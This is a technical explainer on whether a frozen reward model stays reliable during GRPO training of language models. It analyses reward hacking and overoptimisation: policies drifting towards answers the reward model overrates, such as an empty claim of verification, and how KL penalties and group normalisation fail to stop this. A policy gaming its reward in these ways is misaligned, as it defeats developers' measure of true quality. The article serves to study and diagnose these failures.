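# Whether a frozen reward model stays reliable enough for GRPO training

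## What does it mean to freeze the reward model in GRPO?

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement-learning algorithm for training large language models. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, each answer receives a score, and training makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced the algorithm in *DeepSeekMath* while training a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. Wolfe describes it in *GRPO++* as the optimiser behind most open-source reasoning models.

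In mathematics or programming, a rule-based verifier can often supply the scores by matching the final answer against a known result or running the code on test cases. No such rule exists for helpfulness, tone or the quality of an essay, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to score those. Usually they train it once, before reinforcement learning begins, and then freeze it, which means they leave its weights unchanged. The language model it scores keeps changing, so a reward model fitted to the old answers may not score the new ones reliably.

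### Three models

The *policy* $\pi_\theta$ is the language model being trained, and $\theta$ stands for its weights. Given a prompt $q$, it assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(o \mid q)$ to every possible answer $o$.

The *reward model* $r_\varphi$ takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. Its training data are typically comparisons: two answers to the same prompt, with a mark against the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns a pair of scores into the probability that answer $a$ beats answer $b$:

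$$P(a \succ b \mid q) = \sigma\big(r_\varphi(q,a) - r_\varphi(q,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Training then minimises the negative log-probability of the recorded choices, where $a_w$ is the winner and $a_l$ the loser of each pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{BT}(\varphi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(q,\,a_w,\,a_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\varphi(q,a_w) - r_\varphi(q,a_l)\big)\big]$$

*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) describes this loss as the default for reward modelling with pairwise preferences. The loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so the data determine the scores only up to an additive constant, as *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) points out. Because both answers in a pair belong to the same prompt, that constant can even vary from prompt to prompt without changing the loss. The comparisons therefore support little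 more than ranking answers to the same prompt. A score of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another does not show that the first answer is better.

Some reward models used with GRPO are trained without human comparisons. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a helpfulness model trained on 66,000 pairs of answers, with another language model choosing the winners, and a safety model trained on single answers labelled safe or unsafe. The reward model in *DeepSeekMath* was trained on labels from a rule that checked answers. Each of these reward models was trained on a finite set of answers that particular models had written before the GRPO run began.

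The *reference model* $\pi_{ref}$ is a copy of the policy, from which the trained policy pays a penalty for departing. The size of the departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, in nats:

$$D_{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{ref}) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(o \mid q)}{\pi_{ref}(o \mid q)}\right]$$

The penalty is zero when the policy and the reference model have the same distribution over answers, and it grows as the policy gives more probability to answers the reference model would rarely produce. Shao and colleagues describe this kind of penalty as the standard defence against over-optimising a reward model.

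### One step of GRPO

A step begins with a snapshot of the policy, $\pi_{\theta_{old}}$. For each prompt in a batch the snapshot generates a group of $G$ answers, and the reward model gives them the scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$. Each answer's advantage is its score minus the group mean, divided by the group standard deviation:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

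Suppose four answers score 2, 1, 1 and 0. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is about 0.71, so the advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training will reinforce the first answer, discourage the last and do neither to the middle two. Scores of 7, 6, 6 and 5 would give the same advantages, because subtracting the mean removes the constant that the Bradley–Terry loss leaves undetermined. This is why Shao and colleagues remark that GRPO suits the comparative nature of reward models.

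In the basic version, every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer gets that answer's advantage. In the version with process supervision, the reward model scores each reasoning step, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores of the steps that end at or after it.

The policy then moves so as to increase an objective to which every token contributes. Let $\rho_{i,t}$ be the probability of the $t$-th token of answer $i$ under the current policy, divided by its probability under the snapshot. Let $\bar\rho_{i,t}$ be the same ratio after clipping, which holds it between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. The token's contribution is

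$$u_{i,t} = \min\big(\rho_{i,t}\,\hat{A}_i,\; \bar\rho_{i,t}\,\hat{A}_i\big) - \beta\, D_{KL}[\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{ref}]$$

and the objective averages these contributions, first over the tokens of each answer and then over the answers in the group:

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,\underset{i}{\mathrm{mean}}\;\underset{t}{\mathrm{mean}}\; u_{i,t}\Big]$$

Clipping limits how far one batch of answers can push the policy. If an answer has a positive advantage, raising a token's probability no longer increases the objective once the ratio passes $1+\varepsilon$. If the advantage is negative, lowering the probability no longer increases the objective once the ratio falls below $1-\varepsilon$. Shao and colleagues estimate the KL term at the sampled tokens as $x - \log x - 1$, with $x = \pi_{ref}/\pi_\theta$. This estimate is never negative and averages to the true divergence.

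The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the reference model, and its value varies widely in practice. Shao and colleagues sampled 64 answers per question and set $\beta$ to 0.04, while DeepSeek-AI sampled 16 and set it to 0.001. Wolfe notes that many developers of reasoning models drop the penalty, since a model that is learning to reason at length has to move far from where it began. Clipping is then the only restraint left in the objective, and it limits how much the policy changes in each update but not how far it moves over the whole of training.

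### The difference from PPO

GRPO is derived from Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), long the usual algorithm for this kind of training, and keeps PPO's clipped update. The two differ in the baseline they use to judge an answer. PPO trains a value function, or critic, which is another network, typically about as large as the policy, that predicts the reward still to come from each point in an answer. GRPO uses the group's mean score instead. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes PPO as updating an actor (the policy) and a critic, and GRPO as updating only the actor.

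Dropping the critic saves a lot of memory, and the critic is awkward to train because the reward model usually scores only the end of an answer. DeepSeek-AI's own comparison, on competition mathematics with a 16-billion-parameter model, suggests that GRPO's advantage is mostly convenience. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with one of its settings at the default value, but came close after careful tuning.

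A frozen reward model is as much of a liability under PPO as under GRPO. PPO has a critic, which GRPO drops, and the critic is trained alongside the policy while the reward model usually stays fixed. This gives no protection, because the critic learns to predict the reward model's scores. If the reward model begins to overrate some type of answer, the critic will in time learn to predict the inflated score, and nothing in its training will expose the inflation.

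PPO subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, so the penalty becomes part of the advantage. GRPO instead puts the penalty directly into the loss, so its advantage depends only on the reward model's scores.

### Rounds, steps and updates

Shao and colleagues set out the full procedure as Algorithm 1 of *DeepSeekMath*. It has three loops, one inside the other:

1. **Round** (repeated $I$ times). Copy the current policy into the reference model. Run $M$ steps. Then train the reward model further.
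2. **Step** ($M$ in each round). Draw a batch of prompts, take the snapshot $\pi_{\theta_{old}}$, sample $G$ answers to each prompt, score them with $r_\varphi$ and compute the advantages.
3. **Update** ($\mu$ in each step). Adjust the policy's weights to raise the GRPO objective on that same batch.

Shao and colleagues set $\mu$ to 1 in their main run. The policy therefore still equals its snapshot at each update, so every ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is 1 and clipping has no effect.

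At the end of each round, the reward model is trained further from its old weights on new data built from the policy's latest answers, with 10% historical data mixed in. Replaying old data is a common precaution against a network losing what it learned earlier. The next round starts by resetting the reference model to the current policy, so the KL penalty starts again from zero. When Shao and colleagues introduced GRPO, they already doubted that training the reward model once would be enough, writing that as training goes on, the old reward model "may not be sufficient to supervise the current policy model". They did not measure how insufficient it becomes, and their experiments with the iterative version covered two rounds.

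When $I = 1$, the reward model is retrained only after the policy has finished learning. Ordinary, non-iterative GRPO with a learned reward therefore uses a fixed reward model throughout training.

### Frozen for a round, or for the whole run

A reward model can be "frozen" for one round or for many. If it is *frozen for a round*, its weights stay fixed for $M$ steps and then change. Every version of Algorithm 1 does this, including the iterative one, and the scores need to stay reliable only over the distance the policy moves in those $M$ steps. If the reward model is *frozen over many rounds*, or in the extreme case for the whole run, the policy's changes accumulate while the reward model stays the same, so evidence that it stayed reliable for one round is weak evidence that it would for ten.

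Freezing the reward model over many rounds saves the computing time and the labels for new answers that further training would require. Labeling takes little effort if a rule can supply the labels, as in *DeepSeekMath*, but much more if people must do it. *DeepSeek-R1* cites reward hacking, along with the resources and added complexity of retraining, as reasons for using no neural reward model on reasoning tasks.

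Algorithm 1 resets the reference model and retrains the reward model at the same point, but a developer can do one without the other. DeepSeek-AI trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps and replaced the reference model every 400. That run used rule-based rewards, so it had no reward model. If a developer used the same schedule with a frozen reward model, the KL penalty would measure the policy's distance from the latest reference model, many resets after the reward model was trained. That distance could stay small throughout, even as the policy moved to answers too different from the reward model's training data to support its scores.

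A rule-based verifier has no learned weights, so the distinction between a frozen and an updated reward model doesn't apply to it. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reproduces Algorithm 1 for this case without the reward-model update.

### Stale answers are a different problem

GRPO also temporarily freezes the snapshot of the policy that generates the answers. In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) define *rollout staleness* as the number of policy updates that one phase of sampling supports (a rollout is a sampled answer). Staleness is 1 when every update uses fresh samples, but it is usually around 4. DeepSeek-AI generated 8,192 answers at a time and split them into 16 batches, which is a staleness of 16 by this definition.

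Tian and colleagues raised it to 1,024, on mathematics problems with verifiable answers. With the usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, more tokens fell outside the range as the policy moved away from the old samples, and accuracy levelled off early. With a much wider range, the policy learned well at first and then collapsed. They traced the collapse to low-scoring answers whose opening words the current policy had become very unlikely to write. The updates kept adjusting the rest of these answers, although the policy would hardly ever get that far. After they excluded these answers, training with only four phases of sampling matched or beat standard GRPO on four of five models.

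The reward in those runs was sound, since a correct answer remains correct however old the sample is. The damage came from training on text that the policy no longer writes. A frozen reward model can cause a different problem by scoring the policy's latest text inaccurately. Sampling more often fixes staleness but doesn't correct the reward model's errors. It may well make them appear sooner, because the reward model has to score the policy's new behavior earlier.

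### What counts as reliable enough

A reward model is *reliable enough*, for a given policy at a given point in training, if optimising its scores still improves the true quality of the policy's answers, even if some scores are wrong. True quality here means the gold reward, which is a trusted measure that training does not use, such as an answer key or careful human judgement. The reward model's score, which training optimises, is the proxy reward.

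An idealised case makes the criterion more exact. Suppose that a small update multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{\eta \hat{A}(o)}$, rescales so that the probabilities sum to one, and changes nothing else. Write $g(o)$ for the gold reward. Then the gold reward on that prompt begins to change at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\eta}\,\mathbb{E}[g]\,\Big|_{\eta=0} = \mathrm{Cov}_{o \sim \pi_\theta}\big(\hat{A}(o),\, g(o)\big)$$

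Quality rises if the current policy's better answers to the prompt tend to receive higher scores. A real network shares its weights across prompts, so it will not follow the formula exactly, but the covariance is still the quantity to examine. Because the covariance depends on $\pi_\theta$, it can change sign during training even though the reward model has not changed.

Accuracy on a test set is a different property. It is the share of pairs that the reward model ranks correctly in a fixed collection, usually of answers by other models, with every pair counted equally. Suppose a group has eight answers. Seven are ordinary, with gold rewards from 0.4 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1, and the reward model gives each its gold reward. The eighth is worthless, with a gold reward of 0, but the reward model gives it a score of 3 because of a trick of phrasing. The reward model has ranked 21 of the 28 pairs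 correctly, or 75%. Yet the worthless answer gets an advantage of about 2.6, the best answer gets about 0.02, and the other six get negative advantages. The covariance is also negative, and the update makes the policy worse. If the test set contains no answers with that trick, the measured accuracy is 100%.

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) draws the same distinction and tests it. It calibrated two reward functions on answers by four other models, fixed them, and then compared their scores with an answer key on the 25,600 answers that a small policy, Qwen3-1.7B, produced in each training run. For the paper's own reward, the gap between its scores and the answer key stayed flat, and the average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy. This result is favourable, but the training run was short, since 25,600 answers is about three of DeepSeek-AI's sampling phases.

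The criterion also concerns how the reward model ranks answers more than the level of its scores. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) re-tested a frozen scorer on answers from policies in training, some of them trained with PPO. In the healthy runs, the scorer's ability to rank those answers held steady, while the best cut-off between good and bad answers varied between 0.33 and 0.64. GRPO subtracts each group's mean score, which cancels any drift that raises all the scores in a group by the same amount. This does not protect a developer who converts the scores to pass or fail at a fixed threshold. In one run, the scorer's ranking ability fell from 0.968 to 0.932, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Over the same 170 steps, the share of answers the policy finished fell from 36% to 2%, and the scorer had never been fitted to unfinished answers.

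## Why does a reward model lose accuracy when its weights have not changed?

Accuracy depends on the answers as well as on the weights. For one prompt, with $g$ again standing for the gold reward, on-policy accuracy is the probability that the reward model and the gold reward put two answers from the current policy in the same order:

$$\mathrm{Acc}(\pi_\theta) = \Pr_{a,b \,\sim\, \pi_\theta}\big[\, r_\varphi(a) > r_\varphi(b) \iff g(a) > g(b)\,\big]$$

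Freezing fixes the reward model $r_\varphi$, but training keeps changing the policy $\pi_\theta$ and therefore the answers being scored. Accuracy can fall for three reasons. First, the policy may write answers that were rare in the reward model's training data. Second, optimisation favours answers that the reward model scores too highly. Third, if the reward model is too simple to represent the true reward, its best fit depends on which answers it was trained on.

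### Answers that were rare in the training data

Training a reward model minimises its average loss over the training answers. If one answer in 10,000 is of an unusual type, even a large error on that type barely raises the average, so training does little to correct it. If the policy later writes that type half the time, the same error makes half of its scores wrong. Tang, Chen and He (2026) call this reward shift in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually means training a policy against a model of human preferences.) They describe a feedback loop in which the policy drifts towards answers that the reward model scores less reliably, and further optimisation amplifies the errors.

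The same thing happens with hand-written reward functions. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars help regulate the flow. The true reward is low total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. With ordinary human driving, higher average speed goes with shorter commuting time. But when the autonomous cars optimised average speed, they blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway moved freely while the drivers stuck on the ramps never got to work. Human drivers rarely stop indefinitely on a ramp, so ordinary traffic had not exposed the flaw in the proxy.

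Laidlaw and her or his colleagues' other settings included a language model trained against a small reward model and judged by a larger one.

In that setting too, Laidlaw and colleagues found that score and true reward correlated on the starting policy's answers, but that the correlation broke down after optimisation.

### Answers whose scores err upwards

Selecting answers by score favors overrated answers as well as good ones, even when the policy stays among familiar answers. Each score can be written as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the answer's true quality and $X$ is the reward model's error. If $V$ and $X$ are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1, the errors average zero over all answers, but the answers that score 2 have an average quality of 1 and an average error of 1.

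Selecting answers by score inflates the scores under both a hard cut-off and a KL penalty, but in the normal example only the hard cut-off makes the ranking less accurate. Keeping only the top tenth of answers by score lowers the correlation between score and quality from 0.71 to 0.38, because the remaining scores lie close together while quality still varies a good deal. The policy that maximises mean score minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence instead multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor proportional to $e^{U/\beta}$, where $U$ is the answer's score. This raises average quality and average error by $1/\beta$ each without changing the spread of either, so the reward model still ranks 75% of pairs correctly.

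### A reward model that is too simple

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, analyse a reward model that cannot represent the true reward with any setting of its weights. Let $\mathcal{L}^{\pi}(\varphi)$ be the Bradley–Terry loss averaged over pairs of answers from policy $\pi$. Let $\varphi^{\circ}$ minimise that loss for the starting policy $\pi_1$, and let $\varphi^{*}$ minimise it for the current policy $\pi_i$. By definition,

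$$\mathcal{L}^{\pi_i}(\varphi^{\circ}) \;\ge\; \mathcal{L}^{\pi_i}(\varphi^{*})$$

If some setting of the weights reproduced the true reward exactly, it would minimise both losses and the two sides would be equal. Otherwise, no setting fits every answer, and training favours accuracy on the answers most common in the data, even with unlimited data from the starting policy.

A reward model can misrank answers even when similar ones are not rare in its training data, as an invented example shows. Let $x$ be an answer's length relative to the ideal length, and let its quality be $2x - x^2$, which rises until $x = 1$ and then falls. Suppose the reward model's score can only be a linear function of length, and that 90% of its training answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and 10% evenly between 1 and 2. The least-squares line has a slope of +0.38, so the model ranks every pair of short answers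 correctly and every pair of overlong answers wrongly. If the proportions are reversed, the slope is −0.38, and the model misranks every pair of short answers instead.

It is less clear how much limited capacity matters for large reward models. Ackermann and colleagues illustrated the problem with a network of only four hidden units and a bumpy reward over two dimensions. The network's accuracy on the policy's own samples fell quickly, and the true reward rose at first and then fell. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual reward model as a whole pretrained language model with a new output that gives a single number. A network of that size may well represent one consistent judge's preferences, in which case missing data would matter more than a lack of capacity. But no network, however large, can use a single score to reproduce the choices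 of raters who disagree systematically.

The inequality also compares two reward models on the same answers, so it does not prove that the old reward model's loss has risen since training, because the new answers might be easier to rank.

### How large the error can become

Knowing the reward model's average error on its training distribution, and how far the policy has moved from that distribution, one can put a ceiling on its average error now. Let $D$ be the distribution of prompts and answers in the training data, let $D_\theta$ be the distribution that the current policy produces, and let $e$ be the score minus the true reward. The ratio $w = D_\theta / D$ measures how much more common an answer has become. An average over the new answers is then a weighted average over the old ones, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

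$$\mathbb{E}_{D_\theta}|e| = \mathbb{E}_{D}\big[w\,|e|\big] \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{D}[w^2]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{D}[e^2]}$$

The chi-squared divergence is $\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{D}[(w-1)^2]$. Because $w$ averages 1 over the training data, $\mathbb{E}_{D}[w^2]$ equals $1 + \chi^2$, and therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_{D_\theta}|e| \le \sqrt{(1+\chi^2)\;\mathbb{E}_{D}[e^2]}$$

Tang and colleagues prove this inequality for any function with a finite mean square and apply it to reward models whose scores lie between 0 and 1. The inequality requires that the training distribution give some probability to everything the policy writes and that the divergence be finite.

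If the root-mean-square error is 0.1 and the divergence is 99, the bound permits a mean error of $\sqrt{100} \times 0.1 = 1.0$, the largest possible on a scale from 0 to 1. This worst case occurs if the reward model errs by 1 on 1% of its training answers and is exactly right on the rest, and the policy then writes only answers from that 1%. A reward model that errs by 0.1 on every answer has the same root-mean-square error and therefore the same bound, but its mean error stays at 0.1 whatever answers the policy writes.

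The bound also becomes useless quickly. By Jensen's inequality, $1 + \chi^2$ is at least $e^{D_{KL}}$, where the KL divergence runs from the policy's distribution to the training distribution. With a root-mean-square error of 0.1, the bound therefore reaches 1.0 by the time the KL divergence is 4.6 nats. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that the chi-squared divergence grows faster because, as the policy makes a rare answer more likely, that answer's contribution to the KL divergence grows with the logarithm of $w$, while its contribution to the chi-squared divergence grows with $w$.

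GRPO depends on ranking, and for ranking the guarantee is weaker still. Two independent answers to one prompt have the ratio $w(a)\,w(b)$, whose mean square is $(1+\chi^2)^2$ if $\chi^2$ now refers to that prompt alone. Applying the same inequality to pairs gives

$$\text{new share misranked} \;\le\; (1+\chi^2)\sqrt{\text{old share misranked}}$$

For a reward model that misranks 5% of its training pairs, the right-hand side reaches 100% at a divergence of about 3.5.

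The prompts can shift as well as the answers. Tang and colleagues show that the factor $\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$ is at most the product of one factor for the change in prompts and another for the change in answers, so factors of 2 and 5 give at most 10. A developer who runs GRPO on prompts unlike those in the preference data therefore starts with a looser error bound, even before training changes the policy. The developer also can't measure the error in the bound directly, because it compares scores with the true reward, while preference labels record only which of two answers someone preferred.

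### An overrated feature

An invented example shows how accuracy can fall without any change in the reward model, and why a later recovery may not mean that its rankings have become more reliable. Suppose the reward model overrates answers that end by claiming to have verified the result. It ranks 95% of pairs correctly when both answers make the claim or neither does, but only 20% when exactly one does, which is much worse than guessing.

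Let $p$ be the share of the policy's answers that make the claim. Two independent answers differ in this respect with probability $2p(1-p)$, so

$$\mathrm{Acc}(p) = 0.95 - 0.75 \times 2p(1-p)$$

| Share of answers with the claim | Pairs in which exactly one has it | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.2% | 94.9% |
| 0.01 | 2% | 93.5% |
| 0.1 | 18% | 81.5% |
| 0.4 | 48% | 59% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 57.5% |
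| 0.9 | 18% | 81.5% |
| 1 | 0% | 95% |

At the start, a test set of 1,000 pairs from the policy would contain about two troublesome pairs, and nobody would notice them. Training then makes the claim more common because the claim raises the score. If the odds of the claim kept doubling, accuracy would fall below 90% after about five doublings and rise above 90% again after about fifteen. A developer who measured accuracy only at the beginning and the end would find 95% both times.

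After its accuracy recovers, the reward model still has the same error, but the policy no longer writes the answers that would expose it. If the empty claim lowers an answer's gold reward by 0.3, every answer now scores 0.3 lower than it would without the claim, even though the reward model ranks the answers correctly against each other. Training is also unlikely to undo the damage, because when an answer without the claim does appear, the reward model usually ranks it below the others, and the update makes such answers even rarer.

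### Low average error and a bad policy

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) studies the general case of this example. It examines what a reward model's low average error guarantees about the policy that results from optimisation. It measures a policy by its *regret*, which is how far its true reward falls below the best policy's, as a share of the gap between the best policy and the worst. An *error-regret mismatch* occurs when a reward model has a low average error on its data distribution, but a policy that is optimal for that reward model has high regret.

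Fluri and colleagues show that if the data distribution gives every possible answer some probability, a sufficiently small average error guarantees low regret. But the error has to be small compared with the probability of the rarest answers that could do harm. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible answers of 100 tokens, and most of them have a probability too small to matter in any real data set. Fluri and colleagues also show that, for any fixed error above zero, some data distributions allow a mismatch between error and regret.

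A reward model can be accurate on its training data and still be wrong about the answers a policy learns to write. Suppose every ordinary answer to a prompt has a true reward of 0.5, and one worthless answer, with a true reward of 0, makes up 0.1% of the training data. The reward model scores the ordinary answers correctly but gives the worthless one a score of 1. Its mean absolute error on the training data is only 0.001, but the policy that maximises its score writes the worthless answer every time and so has the highest possible regret.

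Fluri and colleagues find that similar problems persist when a penalty holds the policy near a reference model. In the example, let the reference model write the worthless answer one time in a thousand, and let the policy maximise its mean score minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy writes the worthless answer about 13% of the time. With $\beta = 0.05$, it does so about 96% of the time. (GRPO divides the scores by each group's standard deviation, so these values of $\beta$ do not carry over to it directly.)

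*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) observes that methods which simply maximise a reward model learned from fixed data are prone to overoptimisation unless the data cover every candidate policy well. Covering the starting policy and the best one isn't enough, since a bad policy that the data cover poorly may get the highest score.

### Errors with heavy tails

The failure that Fluri and colleagues describe requires only a rare answer with a wrong score. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines how large such errors can be and whether a KL penalty still limits their effect. The score is again quality plus error, $U = V + X$. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so extreme values are rare but still too common to ignore.

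Kwa and colleagues prove that if the starting policy's scores are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, and the score depends only on the finished text, then a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy. Such a policy makes very high-scoring answers more common, though still rare, and barely changes the probabilities of the rest. For example, suppose that under the starting policy a score exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^2$, so one answer in a million scores above 1,000. A new policy that raises this share to 1% has an average score about 20 higher and a KL divergence of about 0.08 nats. If the new policy instead makes one answer in 100,000 score above a million, the average score again rises by about 20, but the KL divergence is only 0.00015 nats.

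If scores are light-tailed, a policy cannot raise its average score much while staying very close to the starting policy. For example, if a score exceeds $t$ with probability $e^{-t}$, moving 1% of the answers above 1,000 raises the average by about 10 but adds about 10 nats of KL divergence from the starting policy, and a higher threshold does not reduce the divergence needed for the same gain. The same limit applies to quality if it is light-tailed. When the score is heavy-tailed and quality is not, a policy can therefore score far higher than the starting policy while its answers are about as good as before. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target.

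Kwa and colleagues obtain a similar division when they keep only the answers that score above a threshold and raise the threshold without limit. This is the same selection effect with other distributions of error. If error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, average quality returns to its starting value, because extreme scores almost always come from extreme errors. If error is independent and its tail is light enough, and quality has no upper limit, average quality grows without limit. Independence is essential here. They give a counterexample in which the errors average zero at every level of quality, but only mediocre answers have any error. The highest scores then come mostly from mediocre answers with large positive errors, and average quality stays bounded.

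Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models, based on models of 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, have heavy-tailed scores. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and, with the larger reward model only, 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, though the larger reward model's results on random tokens were somewhat ambiguous. The researchers also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best of these 1% of the time would depart from the chat model by about 13 nats but gain only about 0.02 in average score. However, the search covered a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, and light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors without proving them.

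Neither theory shows that an ordinary training run will fail. Fluri and colleagues consider the worst reward model compatible with a given error, and a policy that fully optimises it. Kwa and colleagues prove that certain policies exist, but note that whether training reaches one depends on its dynamics. GRPO takes a limited number of steps and learns only from answers the policy has sampled. DeepSeek-AI sampled 8,192 answers in each phase. At that rate, an answer with a probability of one in a million appears about once in 120 phases, while a feature with a probability of one in a thousand appears about eight times per phase, so training has many chances to reinforce it.

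Light-tailed errors do not make a run safe either. Other researchers have measured overoptimisation with learned reward models, which should not happen if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues favour the explanation that error and quality are not independent, so optimising for high errors may give the policy features that make its answers worse.

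## Which reward-model errors does GRPO pass on to the policy?

The reward model's scores affect the policy only through the advantages, so an error matters only if it changes an advantage. Each advantage compares one answer with the rest of its group, so the size of an error doesn't determine whether it cancels or can reach the policy at full strength.

### Errors that cancel

Suppose that on one prompt the reward model returns $r_i' = a\,r_i + b$ instead of the correct score $r_i$, where $a$ is positive and both $a$ and $b$ are the same for every answer in the group. The group mean becomes $a\,\mathrm{mean}(r) + b$ and the standard deviation becomes $a\,\mathrm{std}(r)$, so

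$$\hat{A}_i' = \frac{a\,r_i + b - a\,\mathrm{mean}(r) - b}{a\,\mathrm{std}(r)} = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)} = \hat{A}_i$$

Subtracting the mean removes $b$, and dividing by the standard deviation removes $a$, even if $a$ and $b$ differ from prompt to prompt. A reward model might add 5 points to every answer about medicine, or spread its scores for poems ten times as widely as it should, without changing the advantages.

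An error cancels in this way only if it affects every answer in the group equally. Suppose the reward model overrates bullet points, and eight answers are otherwise equally good. If all eight use bullet points, the error has no effect. If only three do, those three get advantages of 1.29 and the other five get −0.77.

### Errors in ranking and spacing

Errors that differ between answers to the same prompt can change the order of the scores, the distances between them, or both. For example, if four answers have true qualities of 0, 1, 2 and 3, correct scores would give advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If the reward model scores them 0, 1, 2 and 10 instead, it still ranks every pair correctly, but the advantages become −0.82, −0.57, −0.32 and 1.70. Training then discourages the second-best answer instead of reinforcing it.

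An error only in the spacing between scores can slow improvement but cannot reverse it, because the covariance between advantage and gold reward cannot be negative as long as no better answer gets a lower score. In this example, the covariance falls from 1.12 to 0.98, so the idealised update described earlier improves quality about an eighth more slowly.

Ranking errors can make the covariance negative, depending partly on how far apart the scores are. In the earlier example of eight answers, a worthless answer with a score of 3 made the update harmful. If it had scored 1.1, just above the best answer's 1.0, the reward model would have misranked the same seven pairs, but the covariance would have been just above zero.

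### What dividing by the standard deviation costs

The division that removes $a$ also removes information about how much the answers' scores differ. One group of four answers might score 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9, and another 0.981, 0.983, 0.987 and 0.989. The differences are 100 times smaller in the second group, yet both groups get advantages of about −1.26, −0.63, 0.63 and 1.26.

In a reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, the gap between two scores corresponds to a probability that the higher-scored answer is better. A gap of 0.8 between the top and bottom scores corresponds to a 69% chance, and a gap of 0.008 to only 50.2%. GRPO discards this difference in confidence when it divides by the standard deviation. The mean square of the advantages is then 1 in every group with any spread, whether the spread reflects real quality or noise.

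The extreme case is a group of $G$ answers that deserve the same score, one of which the reward model overrates by $e$. The mean rises by $e/G$, and the standard deviation is $e\sqrt{G-1}/G$. The overrated answer's advantage is therefore

$$\hat{A} = \frac{e - e/G}{e\sqrt{G-1}/G} = \sqrt{G-1}$$

The advantage no longer depends on the size of the error. It is 2.65 in a group of 8 and 7.94 in a group of 64, whether the reward model overrated the answer by 5 points or by 0.01. These are the highest advantages possible for those group sizes, because the advantages in a group sum to zero and their squares sum to $G$. So even a very small error can produce the strongest reinforcement that GRPO allows. Similarly, an underrated answer gets an advantage of $-\sqrt{G-1}$.

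Some GRPO implementations use the sample standard deviation, which lowers 2.65 to 2.47. Many also add a small constant, such as 0.0001, to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The constant weakens the effect of errors about its own size or smaller, but makes little difference to an error of 0.01.

A larger group gives the overrated answer a higher advantage but also averages it with more answers. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derive the net effect for a verifier that scores answers 0 or 1. Let $s_i$ be the direction in which a change of weights most increases the log-probability of answer $i$, scaled by how fast it increases. If $k$ of the $G$ answers get the higher score, the update from that prompt is

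$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_i \hat{A}_i\, s_i = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,\big(\bar{s}_{high} - \bar{s}_{low}\big)$$

where the bars mark averages over the higher-scoring and lower-scoring answers. Since shifting and stretching the scores leaves the advantages unchanged, the formula holds for any group with only two distinct scores, including one overrated answer among ties. The factor in front is then 0.33 for a group of 8 and 0.12 for a group of 64, compared with 0.5 for a group that splits evenly.

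But a larger group is also more likely to contain an overrated answer. If one answer in 1,000 has an overrated feature and all answers are otherwise equal, the factor averages about 0.0026 with groups of 8 and 0.0078 with groups of 64. The larger groups therefore push the policy towards the feature about three times as strongly per prompt.

### When the answers to a prompt grow alike

In practice, every score in a group is likely to contain some error. Suppose the errors are independent of quality and have standard deviation $\sigma_X$, while true quality within the group has standard deviation $\sigma_V$. The correlation between score and true quality is

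$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_V}{\sqrt{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_X^2}}$$

The table shows how the correlation falls as the answers get closer in quality, with the error spread fixed at 0.3. The last column assumes normal distributions.

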